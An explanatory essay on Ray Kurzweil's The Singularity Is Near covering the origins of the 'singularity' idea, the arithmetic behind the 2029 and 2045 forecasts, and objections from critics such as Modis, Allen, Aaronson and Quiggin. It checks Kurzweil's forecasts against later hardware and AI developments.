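# Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near (2005) and the debate it provoked

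## What does The Singularity Is Near claim?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that information technology improves exponentially, that machines will match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and that people will merge with machine intelligence far greater than their own. He calls this transformation the Singularity and dates it to 2045.

Kurzweil, born in 1948, had spent three decades as an inventor by the time he wrote the book. In 1974 he developed the first software that could recognise printed letters in any font, and in 1976 he turned it into a machine that read print aloud to blind people, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Raymond Kurzweil*. Lemelson-MIT, which gave him a $500,000 prize for invention in 2001, also credits him in its profile *Raymond Kurzweil* with releasing the first commercial speech recognition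 system with a large vocabulary.

Kurzweil began forecasting as part of his work as an inventor. He writes in the prologue that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so an inventor has to design for the components and markets that will exist when the product comes out. He started to model how processors, memory and communications improve, and this modeling led to his books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with a prediction that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence some time before 2050, and he found it hard to see past that point. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was his attempt to do so. During the 1990s he had also developed what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. The 2005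 book extends his account to the fate of the universe and borrows the term "Singularity".

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit. The function y = 1/x has one at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero, y passes a thousand, then a million, and eventually any other number, and at zero it has no value. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density would in theory be infinite.

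The idea of a singularity in human history goes back to a conversation that Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled having with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Kurzweil prints the sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's, but the wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it doesn't mention thinking machines.

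In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil uses this passage as an epigraph in his first chapter but ends the quotation, with a full stop, just before the condition.

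Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word to the idea. By his own later account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he complained that the prospect was already making science fiction harder to write, because a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

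Ten years later, Vinge (1993) laid out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He saw several ways that greater-than-human intelligence could arise: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the singularity. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress, which would bring only a glut of riches without such intelligence. He called the period after the singularity the Post-Human era, and he thought the physical extinction of humanity was one possible outcome.

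Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and has such deep effects that human life is "irreversibly transformed". His definition starts from acceleration, as von Neumann's remark did. In his account, superhuman machines sustain the acceleration once people can no longer think fast enough to drive it.

The growth also stays finite. A quantity that doubles every year has a finite value on every date, however large, whereas 1/x has no value at x = 0. Kurzweil writes that the curve will only look vertical, and only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he calls "singularity" a metaphor for how hard it is to comprehend such a radical shift. He still thinks people can say meaningful things about life after 2045, just as they can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there.

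Kurzweil differs most from Vinge on what becomes of humanity after the Singularity. He expects people and machines to merge, and he holds that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Vinge had allowed for something similar, and even thought that amplifying human minds might be easier than building artificial ones from nothing. But unlike Kurzweil, he offered no assurance that human civilisation would survive. In one of the book's invented dialogues, Molly, a woman living in 2004, worries that she will end up as a machine's "revered pet". Kurzweil, speaking as himself, replies that the entire biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would take almost none of the resources available to the machines. His reply leaves open whether they would want to preserve it.

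People now use "singularity" more loosely than Kurzweil did. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders are declaring its arrival, by which they mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Kurzweil's Singularity also requires humans to merge with machines.

### Linear and exponential expectations

Kurzweil thinks that most people, including experts, get the future wrong because they expect change to continue at its recent pace. They assume linear growth, which adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so it is hard to notice at first and very hard to stop later.

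He explains the difference with a parable. A man stays home to protect the fish in his lake from lily pads, which double in number every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. When the pads still cover less than 1 percent of the water, he decides it is safe to take his family on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the entire lake covered and all his fish dead.

The pads doubled seven times while the family was away, which multiplied them by 2⁷ = 128. The lake was full at the end, so it was 1/128 full, or about 0.8 percent, when the family left. Coverage then rose to 1.6, 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent. The owner's expectation seemed reasonable because the last doubling he saw had added about 0.4 percent of the lake, and seven more steps of that size would have brought the total to only 3.5 percent.

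Kurzweil calls the expectation that change will continue at its current pace the "intuitive linear" view, and his own the "historical exponential" view. He thinks even specialists make the linear mistake because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In 1990, for instance, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. In the mid-1980s the Internet looked negligible, with tens of thousands of nodes, but the number was doubling every year, a rate that multiplies it by 1,024 in ten years. Kurzweil also warns against the opposite mistake. Investors in the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 recognised an exponential trend but priced shares as if it would deliver everything at once.

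The parable explains the arithmetic of exponential growth, but it does not show that computing will keep growing this way. Lily pads stop spreading at the shore, and Kurzweil needs evidence that computing is not near a limit of its own. His answer relies on what he calls paradigms, which are methods of solving a technical problem, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. Each paradigm improves slowly, then fast, then levels off in an S-curve, and by then the pressure to find a successor has produced one. Through these changes, he most closely follows price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. He finds that it grows double exponentially, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially, because cheaper and better computers attract more money for research.

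### Six epochs

Kurzweil argues that the same acceleration began long before computers. He describes evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order, and divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where the information in those patterns is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information resides | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
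| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology that masters the methods of biology |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Biology's methods, human intelligence included, within the technology base | A vastly larger intelligence, mostly nonbiological, that spreads outward |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy in general, saturated with intelligence | |

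Kurzweil connects each row to the next with the principle that "evolution works through indirection". Evolution creates a capability, then uses it in place of the older, slower process to create the next one. Chemistry produced DNA, which could record biological experiments. Evolution guided by DNA then produced brains. A brain lets its owner try out an action in imagination instead of waiting for natural selection to weed out bad ideas, and brains, with the help of thumbs, produced technology.

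Each step is faster than the one before. The most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while Kurzweil estimates that the capacity of computers doubles roughly every year. He concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity alone determines intelligence.

Four of the epochs have already begun. The Singularity starts with the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation, at a speed that depends on whether there is a way around the speed-of-light limit. The first four rows of the table interpret history, and the last two are predictions. The pattern of epochs can't date these predictions, so Kurzweil bases his dates on trends in computer hardware.

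### The chain of forecasts

Kurzweil measures both computers and brains in calculations per second (cps), and estimates that 10¹⁶ cps would be enough to do the work of all the regions of a human brain. In *Questions and Answers*, a companion text to the book, he put the supercomputers of the time at 10¹⁴ cps. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ cps around the end of that decade, and the same power to cost about $1,000 by 2020.

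A fast computer still needs the right software, which Kurzweil proposes to get by reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan and model the brain to learn how it works, then copy its methods. In 2005 they had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he judged that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. From this he concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. Engineers would add the brain's techniques, above all its skill at recognising patterns, to those that AI already had, without needing to copy any particular person's brain into a machine.

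Kurzweil argues that hardware and software together will produce strong AI, by which he means machine intelligence at or above the human level. He will consider strong AI to have arrived when a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges converse with it and cannot tell it from a person. He predicts that a computer will pass by 2029.

Kurzweil expects machines to surpass the human level soon after reaching it. They would keep the advantages computers already have, such as perfect recall of billions of facts and the ability to pass a skill to another machine almost instantly. Signals in a computer travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, compared with about 100 metres per second in a mammal's brain. Machines could also read and rewrite their own source code. Kurzweil draws here on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines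 designs the next more quickly.

Kurzweil claims that people will keep up with machines by putting machines in their brains. These would be nanobots, hypothetical microscopic robots built molecule by molecule with a technology that Kurzweil expects to mature in the 2020s. Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries would interact with its neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and connect brains to one another over the Internet. The machine part of such a mind would double in capacity every year while the biological part stayed fixed, so the machine part would come to predominate in the 2030s.

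Kurzweil sets the Singularity in 2045. He says the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing. The date therefore marks when machine intelligence reaches a certain amount, about fifteen years after he expects the first machine to equal a person. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts interprets the date as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society.

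In 2005, some of these steps had much more evidence behind them than others. Records of the growth in computing power went back a century. The software forecast also assumes that our understanding of the brain will improve at roughly the same rate as brain scans. Nobody had built a nanobot that could operate in the brain.

The book follows roughly this order, from growth through hardware and brain models to "GNR", Kurzweil's abbreviation for the overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he chiefly means strong AI. Two chapters then describe the consequences for the body, work, identity and the cosmos, and the final two defend the argument. Chapter 8 covers the perils, including "unfriendly" AI, the opposite of what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI (AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity). Kurzweil also argues there against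 broad relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of research judged too dangerous. In chapter 9 he answers fourteen criticisms, starting with incredulity.

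## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil extends the price-performance curve for computers until $1,000 buys as much computation as one human brain performs, then adds about a decade for the software, which gives the end of the 2020s. He gets 2045 by following the same curve until the computers produced in one year have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Both dates depend on the curve rising for decades, so he starts with a theory of why it should.

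### Feedback and successive S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the acceleration to two feedback loops, one through tools and one through money. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors use computers to work out many details of the next generation. Investment also grew. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and Kurzweil notes that its annual revenue had passed a trillion dollars by 2005.

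No single technology can sustain exponential growth, so the theory needs a succession of paradigms. In *celebrating* (2020), a set of essays reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil describes one such transition. During the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios. The transistor's S-curve began as the vacuum tube's flattened, and the long exponential trend is made up of a series of such curves.

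He counts five paradigms in computing:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the US census of 1890
- machines built from relays
- vacuum tubes
- separate transistors
- integrated circuits

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. To compare all five, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known machines by how many calculations per second $1,000 bought. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. He expected a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits built from molecules, to take over once transistors were only a few atoms wide. In 2001 he thought that would happen by 2019, but in the book he cites Intel's estimate of 2022.

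Four transitions are a short record from which to predict a fifth, so Kurzweil also argues from the mechanism behind them, which he expresses in equations.

### The growth equations

The appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses two main quantities. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that price-performance is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to price-performance:

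V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

Next he adds the resources spent on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources and price-performance together:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

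The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. An exponential now sits inside the exponent, which makes the growth double exponential.

The algebra holds. Kurzweil also derives double exponential growth from the idea that a network of n users is worth about n log n. He makes a small slip in solving the equation he writes, dW/dt = W + W ln W. If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(eᵗ − 1) rather than the exp(eᵗ) he prints, though the shape is the same.

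Kurzweil's assumptions about how knowledge grows matter more. If knowledge, W, grows as dW/dt = Wᵃ, then any a greater than 1 makes W infinite on a finite date, a true mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considers this case and rejects it, because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. He doesn't consider a below 1, which would describe a field where each advance makes the next one harder. With a = ½, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. Growth is exponential only if a is exactly 1. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because, he argues, innovations multiply one another, as when a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed up a machine by some factor. That is a reason to doubt that a is low, but determining its value requires data.

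### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applies the law to progress in general as well as to computers. He claims the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

He gets this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The rate is lower than that for most of the decade, so adding up the progress continuously gives (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil used the same shortcut in his reply to a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off. He said a century of progress at the current rate would be made in only 25 years, but continuous addition gives 30.

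These corrections matter less than the question of what a "year of progress" is. Kurzweil's main measure for recent times is how long a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years and radio 31, and he estimates that the time now halves every nine years. Faster adoption is real evidence of acceleration, but it is a poor measure of how fast science or medicine advances. The talk summary in *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005) also makes the unit unclear by equating the next 90 years with the last 10,000, most of which saw far less change per year than 2000 did. Neither the 2029 date nor the 2045 date depends on this claim.

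### From one brain to 2029

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by taking a part of the nervous system whose work engineers have already imitated, counting the calculations their version needs, and scaling up to the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for the retina. Its image-processing tissue detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and he estimated from his experience with robot vision that each detection would take about 100 computer instructions, or 10⁹ instructions per second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴. Lloyd Watts, who simulated parts of the auditory system, needed 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10¹⁴ cps. A University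 of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum took 10⁸ cps, and at that rate 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ cps to be safe. He also calculates from the bottom up, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal to get 10¹⁹ cps. He thinks this level of detail would be necessary only to copy a particular person's mind. The first three estimates agree well, but they all extrapolate from hearing, sight and movement to brain regions that nobody had imitated.

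The book gives several dates for when $1,000 will buy a machine capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's growth chart gives 2025, and the curve fitted in the appendix gives 2023. He brings the date forward to about 2020 by assuming the use of idle computers on the Internet and special-purpose chips, which he thinks could save eight years. He expects software that does what the brain does to take about a decade longer, based on his forecast for reverse engineering the brain, and so arrives at 2029.

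### From all brains to 2045

Kurzweil estimates the computing power of the whole human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps), based on ten billion people with 10¹⁶ cps each. He compares this total with the computing power that the world will manufacture in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| cps that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
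| cps produced in the year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each figure in the third row is a billion times the one in the first. Kurzweil chooses 2045 for the Singularity because that billionfold gain would be a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He says the early 2030s are too soon because only equalling human capacity would not be such an expansion.

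The growth from the first column to the second is faster than the rate Kurzweil usually describes. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, and the table allows about 15 years for them, or six months per doubling. At one doubling a year, it would take 30 years, as Kurzweil says. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he shortens this to 25 years because of the second level of exponential growth.

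His own fitted curve gives a similar answer. If S is the cps that $1,000 buys, the appendix has

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve passes 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2049, so the billionfold gain takes 23 years. In 2045 it reaches about 2.4 × 10²⁴, at which point a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps for $1,000, which includes specialized chips and idle computers. From there, reaching 10²⁶ takes only 20 doublings. But the machines produced in the early 2030s would then already have a thousand times humanity's capacity, which makes it harder to explain why the Singularity would have to wait until 2045.

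A slip of four years hardly matters in a forecast of this kind. Kurzweil says that if his brain estimate is a thousand times too low, the Singularity will come only about eight years later, and that even a billionfold error would delay it by only about 21 years. The delays are small mostly because the doubling time is short. With a steady doubling every year, the same errors would still delay the Singularity by only about 10 and 30 years. If doubling took two and a half years, the delays would be about 25 and 75 years.

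### Why a billionfold?

AI Impacts says Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billionfold. That figure might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive must have happened, but his argument doesn't show why the machines of the early 2030s would fall short. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil also compares the hardware produced in one year with all existing brains, when he should use the total stock of hardware. The error is small because, if production doubles every year, all the hardware ever made adds up to only twice the latest year's output, so the correction moves the date by a year at most. AI Impacts adds that machines can beat people at some things, such as accurate recall, without being better overall, and that Kurzweil never puts software progress on a timescale that can be compared with that of hardware.

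The writer Kevin Kelly raised a related problem in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which is that an exponential curve has no special moment. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the Singularity is "not a discrete event", but argued that equal steps on the curve can have unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but it changed ordinary life.

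That seems right, but then Kurzweil has to justify 2045 by the consequences of having that much computing power. He would need to say what a billion times humanity's computing power does that a thousand times does not, and his calculation of the date does not address this.

### Do exponentials end?

The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing the book for *Nature* in 2006, objected that exponential growth never lasts. Kurzweil had already replied to this objection, which he calls the "criticism from Malthus" after the economist who expected population to outrun food. Kurzweil accepts the usual example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until the land can feed no more of them. He also accepts that computing has limits, but he thinks they are very far away.

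A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and Kurzweil calculates that an ideal computer of that weight could perform 10⁴² calculations per second. It would produce little heat if it used reversible logic, which avoids most energy loss by not erasing information. On those figures, all the computing power made in 2045 would fit into a tenth of a milligram. The physicist Seth Lloyd's limit for a kilogram is higher, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but Kurzweil admits that a computer running at that limit would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

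Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for computing to improve, but that doesn't mean engineers will make those improvements on schedule or that anyone will pay for the attempt. Aircraft speeds, for example, levelled off far below the speed of light.

Theodore Modis, another physicist, made the more damaging version of the objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that natural growth follows a logistic curve, an S-curve that starts out like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. This makes forecasting hard because the difference appears late. At 1 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 1 percent below the matching exponential, too little to notice in data that scatter as widely as computer prices. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

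Kurzweil and Modis agree that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but Kurzweil thinks new S-curves will keep starting, while Modis expects the whole series to level off as well. A century of data from the rising part of the curve is compatible with both views. Yudkowsky also doubted the smooth curve, but because he thought superhuman AI might speed up research far beyond it.

### The milestone charts

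To argue that acceleration is older than computers, Kurzweil uses charts of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Each chart plots the time from one event to the next against how long ago the event happened. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line.

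The line may reflect the choice of events. People remember the recent past in more detail, so they tend to list more turning points close to the present. A chart drawn in 1900 might well have shown the line heading for 1900.

Kurzweil anticipated this criticism and plotted fifteen lists of events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which show the same trend. He also used work by Modis, who had condensed 203 events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters. Using many lists is a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself. It is a weaker answer to the charge of recency bias, because modern authors compiled every list and averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. The fifteen lists also aren't independent, since two of them are Modis's own. In the 2002 paper that introduced the clusters, Modis fitted a logistic curve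 to them and concluded that the pace of change had already peaked.

The charts cannot be used to derive a date. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can be projected only when the time axis is linear. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred.

### The hardware record

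Kurzweil did well on supercomputers: Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ cps in 2011, about when he had expected.

Machines costing $1,000 have fallen behind his forecast. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second on 32-bit numbers, or roughly 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. That is about 1/200 of the level he expected by 2020. The gap depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. AI programs can often use less precise numbers, and by Nvidia's most favourable count, which uses 4-bit numbers, the same card reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000, about a sixth of the level he expected.

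Matching the brain may also take less computing power than Kurzweil allowed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, though he stressed how uncertain any such figure is. By that estimate, and with the generous count, by 2025 $1,000 bought enough hardware to match the brain.

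The growth rate is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the late arrival. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the calculations a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's curve required a doubling about every year over that period, and faster doublings later. Spending on computing also rose sharply, which should have sped up the doubling according to his second equation. Using lower-precision numbers made up some of the difference, but designers can't repeat the reduction from 32 bits to 4. The sixth paradigm has not taken over either. Leading processors are still silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack some of them in layers.

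From the generous 2025 figure, the computation that $1,000 buys would have to double 36 more times to reach 10²⁶ cps by 2045, or once every seven months. At the pace Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, that would take about 90 years. The 2029 forecast depends much less on this trend, because a machine that passes the Turing test can run in a data centre that costs billions rather than on $1,000 of hardware.

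## What did reviewers and scientists object to, and what has happened since?

The book impressed newspaper critics in 2005, but they mostly didn't believe it. Janet Maslin, in the *New York Times*, admired its ambition but thought much of it wishful, and noted that Kurzweil dwelt more on benefits than risks. In the *Boston Globe*, the novelist Anthony Doerr found it smart and persuasive, while the columnist Alex Beam described the jeers that believers in the Singularity faced. Many critics compared the book to religious prophecies of the end times, in which the faithful escape death at an appointed hour, and "the Rapture of the Nerds" became the standard joke. Kurzweil insists in the book that his view rests on understanding technological trends, not on faith. The comparison may explain the idea's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether his dates are right.

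### Software and the brain

Several scientists saw no reason to expect the right software on Kurzweil's schedule. The neuroscientist David Linden argued in 2011 that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Scanners may produce data at an exponential rate, but Linden thought understanding was growing closer to linearly. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil gives no baseline, since he never measures how much we know about the brain or how much we need to know.

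If understanding of the brain doubles every year, the baseline matters less than Myers thought. Starting from 1 percent of what is needed, it would take about seven years to reach the goal, and starting from a millionth would take only about twenty. But nobody has shown that understanding doubles at all. Kurzweil infers it from the growth of scan resolution and brain databases, and Linden objected to treating that growth as growth in understanding.

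Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader case in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) outlines their three possible ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045, because each advance in understanding intelligence uncovers further complications that slow the next, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They argued that duplication would not avoid the problem, since an engineer can't learn how a bird's parts work together in flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy. AI Impacts notes that the argument is too qualitative to settle a date, since slow progress may or may not reach a distant goal by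 2045.

Kurzweil (2011) began *Kurzweil responds* by saying that Allen had apparently not read the book. He then cited a benchmark problem in linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a further factor of 43,000.

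Kurzweil answers the objection about complexity by pointing to the genome, as he does in chapter 9. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he thinks would compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it repeats. A mature brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes. He infers that the brain's design must be far simpler than the result, with growth and experience supplying the rest. In the cerebellum, for example, a few genes specify four cell types and a wiring pattern, which the growing brain repeats billions of times with random variation. He concludes that engineers need a system that learns and organises itself, not billions of lines of hand-written rules.

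Kurzweil correctly predicted the kind of system but was wrong about where it would come from. The design of a modern language model is also small compared with the result. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The program shows the network text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold a great deal of information that no programmer put there. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

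Very little of this came from scanning brains. The idea of an artificial neuron dates from the 1940s, and the visual cortex inspired some early image-recognition networks, but the units are much cruder than the neuron models Kurzweil was counting on. In chapter 9 he agreed with critics that the neurons in ordinary neural nets were simplistic, but replied that simulations of brain regions used better ones. The crude neurons turned out to be enough, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he explains their success largely by hardware, since the idea was old but needed cheap computation.

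Brain reverse engineering has fallen far behind Kurzweil's schedule, which called for effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Linden's argument about neuroscience has therefore held up better than Kurzweil's, as have Allen and Greaves's arguments about their first two routes, but they were wrong about the third. A year after their article, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom in AI.

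Software has also kept pace with hardware, at least in language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a similar period, the price-performance of graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years.

### "The Singularity Is Far"

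The computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked Kurzweil's values but doubted his timing. In his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, he agreed that abolishing death would be good, that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and that a machine that argued for its rights with wit and originality should have them. But he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away.

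He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The most important was that researchers first had to answer much easier questions, and couldn't yet do so. He compared human-level AI to P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, which he avoided working on for the same reason. Second, he thought a goal so distant may turn out to be the wrong one by the time anyone gets near it. Third, other people were already thinking about the Singularity, so his effort was better spent elsewhere. Fourth, the "doomsday argument" made him somewhat cautious: if civilisations tend to grow exponentially and then destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live shortly before the end, and we should not be surprised to find ourselves there. Finally, he cited his own experience with AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that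 would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the subroutine for understanding the question.

Only some of these reasons concern the date. Those that do share a weakness, which Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment under the essay: not knowing how to build AI feels like knowing that it is far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. His reply doesn't support Kurzweil's date either, since it implies that nobody could have known, but it has held up better than Aaronson's guess.

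Aaronson's view has since changed considerably. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had once used proving P ≠ NP as an example of a hopelessly distant goal, but in a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in complexity theory, he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

### Cheap computation and the rest of the economy

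The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, took only the computing trend seriously and argued that progress elsewhere had slowed to a crawl. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, he wrote, and nothing recent in biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. Kurzweil replies to this sort of objection in chapter 9, saying that communication has replaced much of the need to travel. He also says energy and transport will eventually improve as fast as computing, but this depends on nanotechnology that doesn't exist yet.

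Quiggin's most interesting point was that the effect of very cheap computation on an economy depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the amount bought varies as p^(−ε), where p is the price and ε the elasticity, then total spending varies as p^(1−ε). If the price halves and ε = 1.5, spending rises by 41 percent and computing takes over a growing share of the economy. If ε = 0.5, spending falls by 29 percent, and computers do much the same things as before for almost nothing while the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one. He would not rule out a few years of extremely fast growth, which is more than most of Kurzweil's critics would concede.

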